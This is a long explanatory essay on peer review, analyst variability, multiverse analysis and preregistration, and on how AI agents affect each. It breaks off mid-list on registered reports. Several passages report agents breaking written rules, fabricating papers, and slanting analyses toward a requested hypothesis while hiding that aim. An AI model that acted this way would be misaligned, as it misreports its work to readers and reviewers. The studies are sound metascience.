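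Baselines are often weak because tuning someone else's method is tedious and earns a scientist little credit. This should matter less with AI agents, which can do the tuning with almost no human labour. The computing can still be expensive. Limozin and colleagues ran the two blended methods only once because of the cost.

The people running an agent can also enforce a fair comparison. *ATTUNE* (2026) describes an agent that looks for ways to train language models faster. In its main comparison with other tuning methods, every method started from the same baseline and got the same number of processor hours. The researchers ran each baseline at least five times to measure the noise, and counted a win only if the difference was larger than the noise.

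Another check measures how much an agent gains from tuning alone. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), agents tried to improve on 20 published baselines, half of which the original authors had already tuned. When the same agent had the same computing budget but could change only the hyperparameters, it achieved a small fraction of the earlier gain, so better tuning explains little of the improvement. On one benchmark, the unrestricted gain was about 11 times the gain from tuning alone because the agent had switched to a different underlying network. The score did improve, but a paper that credited the gain to some other new idea would repeat a mistake from metric learning.

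Because the researchers set the budgets in both studies, neither shows whether an agent would tune a baseline properly if told to. The agents in *Into the Unknown* broke written rules in most of their papers, so an instruction alone is unlikely to be enough. Software could instead use the run log to count the runs and computing time spent on each method, and reject a comparison if either differs between methods.

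A new method and its baseline can have equal tuning budgets and still be tuned unequally. An agent could search a range of learning rates that suits its own method but excludes the best value for the baseline. Designing the new method is also a kind of tuning, and a budget that covers only the final comparison would leave it out. A developer could address both problems by rewarding a second agent for making the baseline as strong as possible, then comparing the two methods on data that neither agent has seen.

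## Experiments that planted errors in papers under review

A paper with a weak baseline gets published only if its reviewers miss the problem or let it pass. In peer review, journals and conferences ask other specialists to read a manuscript and advise the editors whether to publish it. Several medical journals have measured how many mistakes reviewers notice by sending them papers with deliberate errors.

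### How many planted errors reviewers find

Baxt and colleagues wrote a fictitious report of a migraine drug trial, put deliberate errors in it, and sent it to reviewers for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* (*Who reviews the reviewers?*, 1998). The 203 reviewers who replied missed about two thirds of the major errors, and 68% did not notice that the results did not support the conclusions.

The *BMJ*, a British medical journal, got similar results. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (summarized in the Peer Review Congress's *1997 Abstracts*) added eight weaknesses to a paper the journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. About one in six of those who replied found none of the weaknesses, and nobody found more than five. The researchers also hid the authors' names from some reviewers and asked some to sign their reports, but neither step made a clear difference. Signing puts a reviewer's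 reputation at stake, so a lack of incentive probably wasn't the only reason reviewers missed errors.

In the largest test, described in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent three flawed papers to 607 *BMJ* reviewers. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article critical of peer review.

| Experiment | Errors in each paper | Errors found by a typical reviewer |
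|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 10 major, 13 minor | About 3.4 major |
| Godlee and colleagues | 8 | 2 |
| Schroter and colleagues | 9 major, 5 minor | 2.6, 2.7 and 3.0 major in the three papers |

Training helped only a little. Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to a face-to-face course, a self-taught package or no training. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a review of ten trials, reports that trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors on average and untrained reviewers found 2.7. Cochrane has low confidence in this result. The benefit was no longer apparent six months after training, according to ASAPbio, a group that promotes changes in scientific publishing. An AI reviewer wouldn't lose this benefit over time, because its users can give it the same checklist every time.

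Counting the errors that reviewers report may make them look worse than they are, because a reviewer who has found enough to reject a paper has done the job without listing the rest. One of the *BMJ* reviewers wrote in a letter to Times Higher Education that he had listed three fatal flaws, called the paper unpublishable, and offered to look for more if the editors wanted. In Baxt's experiment, 117 of the 199 reviewers who made a recommendation wanted to reject the paper, and only 15 wanted to accept it as it was. If an editor had picked two of them at random, there would still have been a 17% chance that neither recommended rejection.

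Editors also combine several reports. If three reviewers each had a 29% chance of finding each of nine errors, independently of one another, together they would find between five and six on average. Real groups will usually find fewer, because some errors are easier to see and reviewers tend to find the same ones. In the *BMJ* papers, reviewers found the biased randomisation of patients most often.

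### A fake paper sent to 304 journals

For *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?*, published in *Science* in 2013, the journalist John Bohannon tested whether journals check papers at all. He sent versions of a paper about an invented cancer drug, extracted from lichen, to 304 open-access journals that charge authors a fee. The paper claimed that higher doses worked better, but its graph showed no such pattern.

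By the time Bohannon published his results, 157 journals had accepted the fake paper and 98 had rejected it. About 60% of these decisions showed no sign that anyone had reviewed the science. Reviewers at 36 journals pointed out scientific problems, but 16 of those journals accepted the paper anyway.

The neurobiologist Björn Brembs objected that Bohannon had not sent the paper to any subscription journals, so the test could not show that open-access journals were worse. Bohannon also took many of the journals from a list of suspected predatory publishers, which collect fees and do little or no checking. His acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence of how journals in general behave or how well reviewers spot errors. The acceptances do show that an author can find somewhere to publish a bad paper, and an agent could handle the repeated submissions with little effort.

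### Reviewing the same paper twice

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice measured how consistent its reviewing is by giving about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, re-examined it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues reported on the 2021 experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

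| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted, or authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |

The committees disagreed on 26% of papers in 2014 and 23% in 2021. If the 2021 committees had accepted the same share of papers but chosen them at random, they would have disagreed on 35%. In both years, about half the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other.

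Cortes and Lawrence explained much of this by splitting each reviewer's score into three parts: the paper's quality as all reviewers see it, the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. After they removed the effect of harshness or generosity, the paper's quality and the reviewer's personal opinion contributed about equally to the variation in scores. Seven years later, the scores of accepted papers did not correlate with their citation counts, but among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores got more citations. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

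These experiments measure how often committees agree, not how well they find errors. In 2021, the organisers accepted a paper reviewed by two committees if either one recommended it, unless it had a fatal flaw. They rejected four papers on that ground, and in two other cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. These were six of the 203 disagreements, so most of the others were probably about how important or convincing the work was.

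High agreement would not prove that reviewers were right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by choosing the papers with the most references. This is a particular danger with AI reviewers, because two copies of one model may agree by overlooking the same errors.

### Why fraud is harder to catch than error

Reviewers can find biased randomisation because the paper describes how the researchers assigned patients. If researchers describe a perfect procedure but never carry it out, reviewers have nothing to find, because they see only the paper and someone who invents data can make it consistent. The planted-error experiments therefore test reviewers on an easier task than detecting fabrication, and reviewers still miss most of the errors.

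AI reviewers have the same weakness. *BadScientist* (Jiang et al., 2025) found that they often accepted papers an AI agent had fabricated. Papers written by agents also contain many false statements that nobody could detect without the agents' logs.

Luo and colleagues measured how much seeing the run logs and code helps an auditor detect flaws in a research project. They collected projects by Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, and assembled 200 cases for each of four flaws, half with the flaw and half without. An AI auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged each project twice, once from the paper alone and once with the logs and code as well. Both times, it also received the task description and rules for detecting the flaw. The table shows its results from the paper alone, followed by its results with the logs and code added.

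| Flaw | Correct verdicts | Flaws caught | False alarms on sound projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | 57.5% → 72.5% | 67% → 87% | 52% → 42% |
| Test data leaking into training | 45.5% → 80% | 47% → 83% | 56% → 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49% → 73.5% | 42% → 76% | 44% → 29% |
| Picking the best result afterwards | 53.5% → 70% | 32% → 67% | 25% → 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% → 74% | 47% → 78% | 44% → 30% |

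Random guessing would give 50% correct verdicts, so the auditor learned almost nothing from the papers. The experiment's design partly explains this result. The two systems rarely or never leaked data or misused metrics by themselves, so Luo and colleagues added these flaws by hand. For leakage, they changed the code and altered the logs to match. If the paper stayed the same, no auditor could have found the flaw in it, though real leakage often leaves no trace in a paper either.

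The false alarms would be a serious problem. If 100 of 1,000 papers had one of these flaws, the auditor with logs and code would correctly flag 78 of them, but it would also flag 270 of the 900 sound papers. Fewer than one flag in four would be right. Newer models should do better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which dates from 2025, but even a much better model can't find evidence that the paper leaves out.

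### When submissions grow faster than reviewing

Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 1,678 in 2014 to 9,122 in 2021 without any clear increase in disagreement among reviewers. The number of reviewers grew about as fast, from 1,474 to more than 8,000. Reviewing can keep up with submissions when people write the papers, because authors can also review. But if a user has an agent write ten extra papers, the field gains ten papers and no new reviewers.

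Many more papers are already arriving at arXiv, a public server where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post their papers, usually before peer review. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv says that monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years to 40,363 in September 2026, and that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". From October 1, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month and called this a stopgap. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, which was possible because the cap doesn't limit how many people can submit.

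Authors who submit unchecked AI output to arXiv also risk a one-year suspension, as CERN Courier (2026) reports. The evidence must be unmistakable, such as references to papers that don't exist. This rule catches people who didn't read what they submitted, but an agent that checks its references can still get its analysis wrong.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checkable proofs, says about 45% of the manuscripts came with them. That leaves about 400 for people to read. A specialist who spent two days on each would need more than three years.

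A simple example shows what happens when submissions double and the hours for checking do not. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers a year, of which 200 have a serious flaw, and can pay for 2,000 reviews. Each review has a 30% chance of finding the flaw, roughly the rate in the *BMJ* experiments, and the journal rejects a paper if any reviewer finds one. The number of flawed papers that pass is then

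flawed papers × 0.7^(reviews per paper)

| Situation | Submissions | Flawed | Reviews per paper | Flawed papers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 200 | 2 | 98 |
| Submissions double | 2,000 | 400 | 1 | 280 |
| Submissions double, and half of the new papers are flawed | 2,000 | 700 | 1 | 490 |

When submissions double, the number of flawed papers that pass nearly triples, because more flawed papers come in and each gets less scrutiny. The journal could instead choose 1,000 of the 2,000 papers by lottery and review each twice. It would again let through about 98 flawed papers, but it would reject 800 sound ones without review.

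### What to give a reviewer of an agent's work

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the full logs and code with every paper an agent produces. Reviewers also need the data and a way to rerun the code, and they should see the user's instructions, which could reveal a request for a particular result. Such a requirement would be intrusive and hard to enforce for human researchers, but with agents, software that the agent can't edit could save all of this automatically.

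Few human reviewers will read thousands of lines of logs, so an AI auditor would have to screen papers first. If the auditor in Luo's experiment screened the 2,000 papers in the example, of which 400 are flawed, it would flag 313 flawed papers and 480 sound ones, and miss 87 flawed papers. The journal's 2,000 reviews would then cover the 793 flagged papers, about two and a half reviews each, and the reviewers would know what to look for. These figures assume that every flaw is of a kind the auditor can recognise.

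Editors could keep measuring an AI auditor's performance by planting errors in the papers, code and logs it receives. Such tests take up volunteer reviewers' time and may annoy them, but an AI auditor can be tested every day. The planted errors would have to vary, because developers might otherwise train the auditor to recognise the usual ones, and it would score well while missing real errors.

Machine-checked proofs remove much of the problem in mathematics. An author writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program checks that every step follows from the one before. The program would reject a sign error that made a step invalid, however long the proof and whether the author was careless, dishonest or an AI system. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the paper's claim, because the program would also accept a valid proof of a slightly different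 theorem.

People also have to understand the result. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) quotes Thang Luong, who led the company's work on a proof-writing agent, warning of "proof indigestion" when AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them. According to the essay, the gap between proposing ideas and testing them is widening in most other fields. The proof checker Lean can check a theorem about a statistical test, but it can't check whether the patients in a trial were given the drug.

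### What else review is for

Drummond Rennie, an editor at the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, once said that if peer review were a drug, it would never reach the market. That judgement is fair only if peer review is meant to catch errors. *bla bla bla peer review bla bla bla* (2020), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, argues that review is fine for showing that a paper meets the standard of its subfield, but that the reviewers are peers, so if the subfield has bad habits, they will share them.

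Review also makes papers more useful to readers. In a pilot study from the same Peer Review Congress collection as Godlee's experiment, Purcell and Davidoff compared seven medical articles before and after review and editing. Of the 206 substantive changes they found, nearly half added missing information, often about a study's limitations, and only 7% corrected inaccuracies.

These benefits carry over unevenly to agents' papers. An agent can add missing details when a checklist asks for them, so using scarce human reviewers for that would be wasteful. It is harder to give agents the job of deciding whether a result deserves other people's time. The NeurIPS committees judged this inconsistently, but readers will need such judgments more as the number of papers grows.

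## Experiments that gave many analysts the same data

Peer reviewers usually see only the analysis the author chose. *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018) tested how much that choice matters. It gave 29 teams the same data, covering 2,053 football players and 3,147 referees, and asked whether referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. Every team's answer would go into the paper, so no team needed a significant result to be included.

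Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not. Estimates of the odds of a red card for dark-skinned players ranged from 11% lower than for light-skinned players to almost three times as high, with a median of 31% higher. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, and their answers still differed after they commented on one another's methods. Differences in expertise, prior beliefs and the rated quality of the analyses did not explain the spread.

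Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same brain scans and nine hypotheses about which regions respond when people gamble. No two teams processed the scans the same way. Teams often gave different yes-or-no answers about the hypotheses even when their maps of brain activity were similar. Some of the disagreement in such studies therefore comes from the significance threshold, which can turn nearly equal estimates into opposite answers.

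Breznau and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, report that the share of a team's tests that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in teams' conclusions. The analysts' politics made a small difference to test results. The teams most opposed to immigration got a significant result supporting the hypothesis in 28% of their tests, compared with 25% for neutral teams, but the same number of teams in each group, two of 24, concluded that the hypothesis was right.

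These studies may exaggerate the problem, because organisers tend to pick questions on which analysts are likely to disagree. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) instead took a stratified random sample of 100 published studies and had at least five people re-analyse one claim from each. Of the 504 re-analyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. For 34 of the 100 claims, every analyst reached the original conclusion. That number would have been only about 22 if disagreement had been equally likely on every claim, so some claims were more open to disagreement than others. Claims from experiments were more robust than claims from observational data.

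The true rates may be lower because Aczel and colleagues left out studies whose data they could not get or whose results they could not reproduce. The analysts had also seen the original papers, which may have influenced their choices.

### Running every reasonable analysis

The red-card project took 20 months. For anyone who cannot recruit dozens of teams, the project's researchers recommend a multiverse analysis or a specification curve, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*. Steegen and colleagues proposed multiverse analysis in 2016. In it, one researcher runs every reasonable combination of analysis choices. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson published the specification curve in 2020. It plots the results in order of size and adds a significance test for the whole set.

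Suppose a doctor has finished a randomised trial of a painkiller and has three choices to make. She can use patients' pain on the last day or their average pain during the trial. She can include every patient or only those who finished the course, and she can adjust for age or not. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 analyses. The table lists them by size of benefit on a 100-point pain scale.

| Pain measure | Patients | Adjusted for age | Reduction in pain | p-value |
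|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last day | Finishers | No | 5.2 | 0.009 |
| Last day | Finishers | Yes | 4.8 | 0.016 |
| Last day | All | No | 4.4 | 0.028 |
| Last day | All | Yes | 4.0 | 0.046 |
| Average | Finishers | No | 3.0 | 0.13 |
| Average | Finishers | Yes | 2.6 | 0.19 |
| Average | All | No | 2.2 | 0.27 |
| Average | All | Yes | 1.6 | 0.42 |

A specification curve is a graph of this table, with the estimates in order along the top and marks below each one showing the choices behind it. All eight analyses favour the drug, and the marks show that the four significant ones all use pain on the last day. The other two choices hardly matter, so readers can concentrate on which measure of pain is better.

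All eight results come from the same patients, so one lucky sample can make several of them significant at once. To allow for this, the doctor shuffles the labels that show who got the drug, which removes any real effect and leaves the rest of the data unchanged. She runs all eight analyses on the shuffled data and repeats the process 1,000 times. Suppose at least four analyses significantly favour the drug in 25 of the 1,000 shuffles. The p-value for the whole curve is then 2.5%, or 1 in 40. If she had wrongly treated the eight analyses as independent, she would have got about 1 in 40,000.

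This test can show that the results as a whole are hard to explain by chance, but not which measure of pain is right, and it can't detect a flaw that all eight analyses share. The shuffling must imitate how patients came to get the drug, which is easy in a randomised trial but often difficult with observational data.

### AI analysts given the same task

Alizadeh and colleagues gave the immigration question to two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and ran each 20 times. The table compares them with the human teams. The human figures in the first four rows come from a random sample of 20 teams.

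| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyses per team or run | 16 | 53 | 18 |
| Significant, for the hypothesis | 22% | 19% | 23% |
| Not significant | 59% | 77% | 61% |
| Significant, against the hypothesis | 19% | 4% | 16% |
| Concluded that the hypothesis was right | 8 of 72 | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| The same, when told to favour the hypothesis | – | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

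The agents mostly reached the same answer as the human teams, but Codex varied its methods less. A typical pair of Codex analyses shared 70% of their choices, compared with about 45% for Claude Code and for the human teams. Both agents also chose from a narrower range of countries than the human teams.

A larger experiment found the same narrowing. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, copied a study in which 164 finance teams had tested six hypotheses about stock trading. The human study took the equivalent of 27 years of work. The AI version used 150 Claude Code agents and cost $1,558. The agents disagreed for much the same reasons as people. For example, those who measured trading volume in dollars found that it had risen by about 6% a year, and those who counted shares found that it had fallen by about 5%. But all 150 estimated trends with the same basic method, and none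 used an alternative that 58% of the human teams had chosen. (The wording of the instructions may have steered them away from it.)

The choice of model also affected which statistic the agents used. Of the agents running Claude Sonnet, 87% used one kind of statistic to measure how efficient the market was, while every agent running Claude Opus used another.

Gao and Xiao then had AI reviewers comment on each agent's report, which left the spread of answers almost unchanged. When the agents saw the five top-rated reports, many switched methods, but apparently only to imitate them. Of the agents that had measured trading volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

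### How far prompts moved the conclusions

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran AI analysts 4,946 times on three datasets, including the red-card data. They used four language models and five versions of the instructions. In one version, they told the agent that the hypothesis was probably false. In the most extreme version, they told it to find as much evidence for the hypothesis as it could and to leave this aim out of its report. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most extreme version than with the first, depending on the dataset. Telling an agent only that the hypothesis was likely or unlikely made much less difference.

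An AI auditor read the full record of each run and rejected those with serious faults. It rejected 57% of runs under the most extreme instructions and 23% under neutral ones. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap in results between the two groups but did not close it, which means many of the slanted analyses were good enough to pass the audit.

Prompts can also change a conclusion while leaving the estimates almost the same. Alizadeh and colleagues told agents to try defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the hypothesis. The share of Claude Code's estimates that significantly supported the hypothesis rose from about 19% to 26%, but the agent declared the hypothesis right in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2. In 12 of these 20 runs, the agent did not define in its plan what would count as support, and it concluded in favour in at least 10 of the 12. In another run, it declared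 support because 16 of 18 estimates were in the hypothesized direction, whether or not they were significant. The prompt had much less effect on Codex, which declared the hypothesis right in 5 runs, up from 3.

Nobody gave the human teams such an instruction, so the experiment can't show whether agents are easier to steer than people. Both agents also ran on models that their developers have since replaced. In earlier tests by Asher and colleagues, the wording of the request also affected whether agents searched for statistically significant results.

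### Ten papers at about $56 each

Having 150 agents analyse the same data is wasteful, because most of them rediscover the same few options. Gao and Xiao therefore built a system that lists the options once. One agent reads a published paper and its data and lists the options its authors had. Another rejects invalid options and picks the significance test before anyone has seen a result. A third runs the remaining combinations, and a fourth checks the code. Gao and Xiao applied the system to ten papers from a management journal. Analysing a paper cost $28 to $96, with a median of $56, and typically took about three hours.

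The share of valid analyses that gave a significant effect in the published direction ranged from 0% to 78%, depending on the paper and outcome. For one paper, all 216 analyses found an effect in the same direction, but 58% were significant with the paper's definition of the outcome and only 2% with an alternative. Five of the ten papers made a specific claim about their methods that their data did not support, such as that a certain choice did not affect the results.

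The test of the whole curve was less straightforward than in the painkiller example. For the paper with 216 analyses, the system compared the real date of a policy change with 172 other dates and got a p-value of 0.035. An earlier version of the test, which used comparison dates too close to the real one, had given 0.09. A different AI model judged the test invalid because nobody had chosen the policy's date at random.

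Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, applied a similar method to 324 papers. On average, 25% of the analyses kept the published direction with a p-value below 0.10. This figure probably makes the papers look worse than they are, because the agents had to rebuild most of the data themselves and reproduced only 42% of the main estimates. Where they did reproduce the main estimate, an average of 41% of the analyses met both criteria.

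### Requiring agents to report every analysis

At these prices, a journal could require a full multiverse analysis with every paper an agent writes. The main difficulty, as with the list of tests that Sekeres proposed, is deciding which analyses to include. If the doctor leaves average pain off her list, the four remaining analyses are all significant, and her result looks perfectly robust because she has left out the only choice that would weaken it.

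Dang, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *Minimum Specification Perturbation*, measured this danger with data from a job-training programme. They counted how many choices in the analysis had to change before the result lost its support, and found that one was enough. When they shortened the list of analyses to four, up to 58% of the lists contained no analysis that undermined the result, whereas every list of twelve contained at least one.

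An agent can leave out an important option without meaning to mislead. A model from another company repeated the ten-paper study and reached the same overall verdict as the first model on six papers. For one of the others, it never proposed correcting for an existing trend, and 46% of its analyses supported the paper, compared with 10% in the original assessment. In every such case Gao and Xiao observed, the omission made a paper look stronger. They recommend combining lists of options from several models. The agent that wrote the paper should not draw up the list, and whoever does should finish it before seeing any results.

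A journal also shouldn't count copies of one model as independent analysts. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of r, then n copies are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent analysts. With a correlation of 0.5, 150 copies are worth about two. This matters little if the copies are only used to discover which choices affect the answer, but it makes a vote among them nearly worthless.

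An agent can also draw the wrong conclusion from a complete multiverse, as Claude Code did when told to favour the hypothesis. The rule should require the agent to state in advance what pattern of results would support its claim. Bertran and colleagues also propose requiring authors to publish their exact prompts, which would expose an instruction to find a particular answer.

### Hullman's objection to using robustness as a filter

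Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, accepts that software should check papers for plagiarism, invented references and numbers that a paper's own code does not reproduce. She objects to ranking or rejecting papers for results that vary across analyses, failed replications or the lack of a preregistered plan. She argues that nobody has shown these signs reliably identify poor science, though developers of AI reviewers often treat them as if they do.

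The share of analyses that support a claim is not the probability that the claim is true, because the analyses are not a random sample of anything. Four of the doctor's eight analyses were significant, but this does not mean the drug has a 50% chance of working. If she added a third measure of pain, the share could rise or fall without any change in the drug. Analyses may also answer slightly different questions, or only one may be right, in which case it doesn't matter how many others disagree.

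Analyses can also agree because they share a flaw. One of the ten management papers looked fairly robust, with a significant result in 91 of 192 analyses, but 90 of those 91 also found an "effect" before the event that was supposed to cause it.

Hullman makes similar points about the other signals. A false effect can replicate reliably if every study repeats the same measurement error, and a real effect can fail to replicate if the studies are too small. A study can be sound without preregistration, because some valid methods let researchers choose the analysis after looking at the data and correct for that choice. Requiring preregistration everywhere would also penalise exploratory work, which has produced much of the progress in machine learning.

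Her other main argument is that any signal used as a filter becomes a target. Researchers will put more effort into whatever the filter measures and less into things it doesn't, such as better theories and measurements. She suggests that a filter for consistent gains might have discouraged early work on language models, which improved on some tests but not others. An agent rewarded for robust results could learn to choose safe questions, or to fill its list with analyses that barely differ.

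She argues that leaving the final decision to human reviewers does not solve this, because busy people tend to rely on whatever the software flags. She also argues that more checks, even the nearly 7,000 per paper that one model requires, would not help much without a theory of how to interpret them. She wants developers to state what a signal is meant to reveal, under what assumptions, and how authors are likely to respond to it. Her worked example used a statistical model of psychology studies. Knowing whether a result was significant or had replicated helped to judge how strong the effect was relative to the noise, but it did not improve decisions about whether the reported direction was right.

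Reformers can reply that they want disclosure, which does not require studies to pass a test. Bertran and colleagues argued for disclosure a few months before Hullman's paper, on the grounds that readers can recognise a flattering choice of analysis only if authors show the full range. In their finance study, Gao and Xiao share some of Hullman's concern. They say that no study is likely to survive every defensible analysis, and that demanding this could lead authors to report only the checks that pass. But they also found that, under the present system, authors had said nothing about 42% of the choices that most threatened their claims.

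Disclosure is worth having, but an editor with 1,000 submissions will be tempted to sort them by any percentage attached to them. Hullman's objection applies mainly to that percentage. Unlike a score of "50% robust", a statement that the painkiller's benefit depends on how the doctor measured pain gives a reviewer a specific question to answer. Journals could therefore ask for the choices that change the result without asking for an overall score, and developers could keep the score out of an agent's reward. Someone who knows the subject would still have to judge each choice, because automated flags can be wrong. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, most of the flags that experts checked were false alarms.

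## Comparisons of studies judged with and without their results

Reporting every analysis helps readers only if the study is published, and many studies with null results never are. Reformers have therefore tried to get researchers to commit to a plan, and journals to agree to publish the paper, before anyone knows the result.

### Where null results disappear

Publication bias is hard to measure because there is usually no list of the unpublished studies. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, found such a list in the archive of TESS, a US programme that runs survey experiments for social scientists. TESS reviews proposals, turns down most of them, and requires samples large enough to detect the expected effect, so its null results don't come simply from weak studies.

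Franco and colleagues traced 221 experiments from 2002 to 2012. Researchers had published about 60% of those that supported their hypotheses but only 20% of those with null results. Most of this gap arose before any editor saw a paper, because researchers wrote up nearly all the supportive results but never wrote up 65% of the null ones. These figures imply that about 57% of the written-up null results and 63% of the written-up supportive results were published, and Franco and colleagues found no significant difference at that stage.

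They also classified 26 researchers' explanations for not writing up a null result. Fifteen thought the result had no chance of publication, and nine had prioritized other projects. The other two later published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples.

An agent can write up a null result in minutes, so lack of time is no longer a good reason to abandon one. But its user may still delete the run because they expect the paper to be rejected. Better peer review can't correct this, because reviewers never see the paper.

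### Preregistration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) offers evidence for preregistration from 55 large heart trials of drugs and supplements, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 were preregistered, and all 25 published later were. The treatment had a significant benefit on the main outcome in 17 of the earlier trials (57%) and 2 of the later ones (8%).

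In 12 of the 25 later trials, the researchers found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the main one. If they had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, they could have claimed success in about half of the trials, which is close to the earlier rate.

Among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, the paper's lists show a benefit in 7 of 14 earlier trials and 1 of 21 later ones. The earlier trials more often measured intermediate signs, such as blood pressure or artery width, which a drug may change without preventing any deaths, but this does not explain the drop. Placebo use does not explain it either, because the share of trials that used a placebo hardly changed.

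Other explanations are harder to exclude. Ordinary heart care improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute became more involved in designing trials. Every trial in the sample switched to registration at the same time, so the effect of registration cannot be separated from the effects of anything else that changed around 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the drop.

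*Preregistration in practice* (Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared psychology studies from the same years and found no such effect. It matched each of 193 preregistered studies, all of which had earned a prize or badge for preregistration, with an unregistered study on a similar topic. The share of positive results was 69% in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. Effects were slightly smaller in the preregistered studies, but the difference could be due to chance. The preregistered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 participants against 116.

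The equal rates may hide a real difference, because van den Akker and colleagues had to count results differently in the two groups. In preregistered studies they counted only tests of registered hypotheses. In the others they counted nearly every test in the results section, including minor ones that may not have tested any prediction. Earlier studies that looked at each paper's main hypothesis found positive results in 79% to 96% of ordinary psychology papers. Larger samples also detect more real effects, which could offset a drop in false positives, but adjusting for sample size made no difference here.

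Another possibility is that many registrations restrict very little. The main registry for economics experiments asks for basic facts and makes a detailed analysis plan optional. *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) examined 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised trials in leading economics journals for signs of p-hacking, such as too many results just past the significance threshold. Registration alone made no detectable difference, but the 44 articles that also had a registered analysis plan showed fewer of these signs.

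Careful economists may be more likely to write plans, and Brodeur and colleagues warn that the benefit of plans might not last if journals made them compulsory. This doubt is serious for agents, because an agent can produce a ten-page plan in seconds, so the plan is no evidence that the agent is careful. The plan can help only by limiting what the agent does after it sees the data, and only if somebody enforces the plan.

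Journals rarely make researchers follow their preregistered plans. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* describes an analysis of 92 published, preregistered studies of electrical activity in the brain. Only 15 fully followed their registration, and on average the papers matched 60% of the registered plan. Peter Clayson, who led the analysis, does not think this implies fraud. He suspects that busy researchers see little point in reporting small changes.

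*Practical routes to preregistration* (Binney, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports that few if any journals require editors or reviewers to check a paper against its plan. It also notes that one popular registry, AsPredicted, lets researchers keep a plan private indefinitely. Somebody could therefore register ten contradictory predictions and reveal only the one that came true, and an AI agent could register thousands. A registry that publishes every plan after a fixed period would expose this, and software could compare each plan with the finished paper.

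Even well-known reformers have misreported what they preregistered. In 2023, John Protzko and colleagues published a paper on 16 new findings from laboratories that had used preregistration, large samples and open reporting. According to the Amsterdam psychology magazine Spiegeloog, 86% of the replications were significant in the expected direction, and the effects averaged 97% of their original size. The team presented this as evidence that the reforms work, and stated that its own analyses were preregistered.

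Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer, two critics of the paper, examined the project's public records and found that this was untrue of the analyses behind the main claim. The journal, *Nature Human Behaviour*, retracted the paper in September 2024. Its authors included Brian Nosek, who runs the Center for Open Science, and Leif Nelson, a co-author of *False-Positive Psychology*. The retraction removes one of the most encouraging results in favour of the reforms, though it does not show that they fail. The study could not have shown that the reforms caused the high replication rate, because it had no comparison group that worked without them. The public records made it possible to prove the misstatement, but this happened only after publication, when outsiders read them.

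### Registered reports

A registered report adds a promise from the journal. The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) describes the steps:

1. The authors submit their research question, hypotheses and proposed methods before doing the study.
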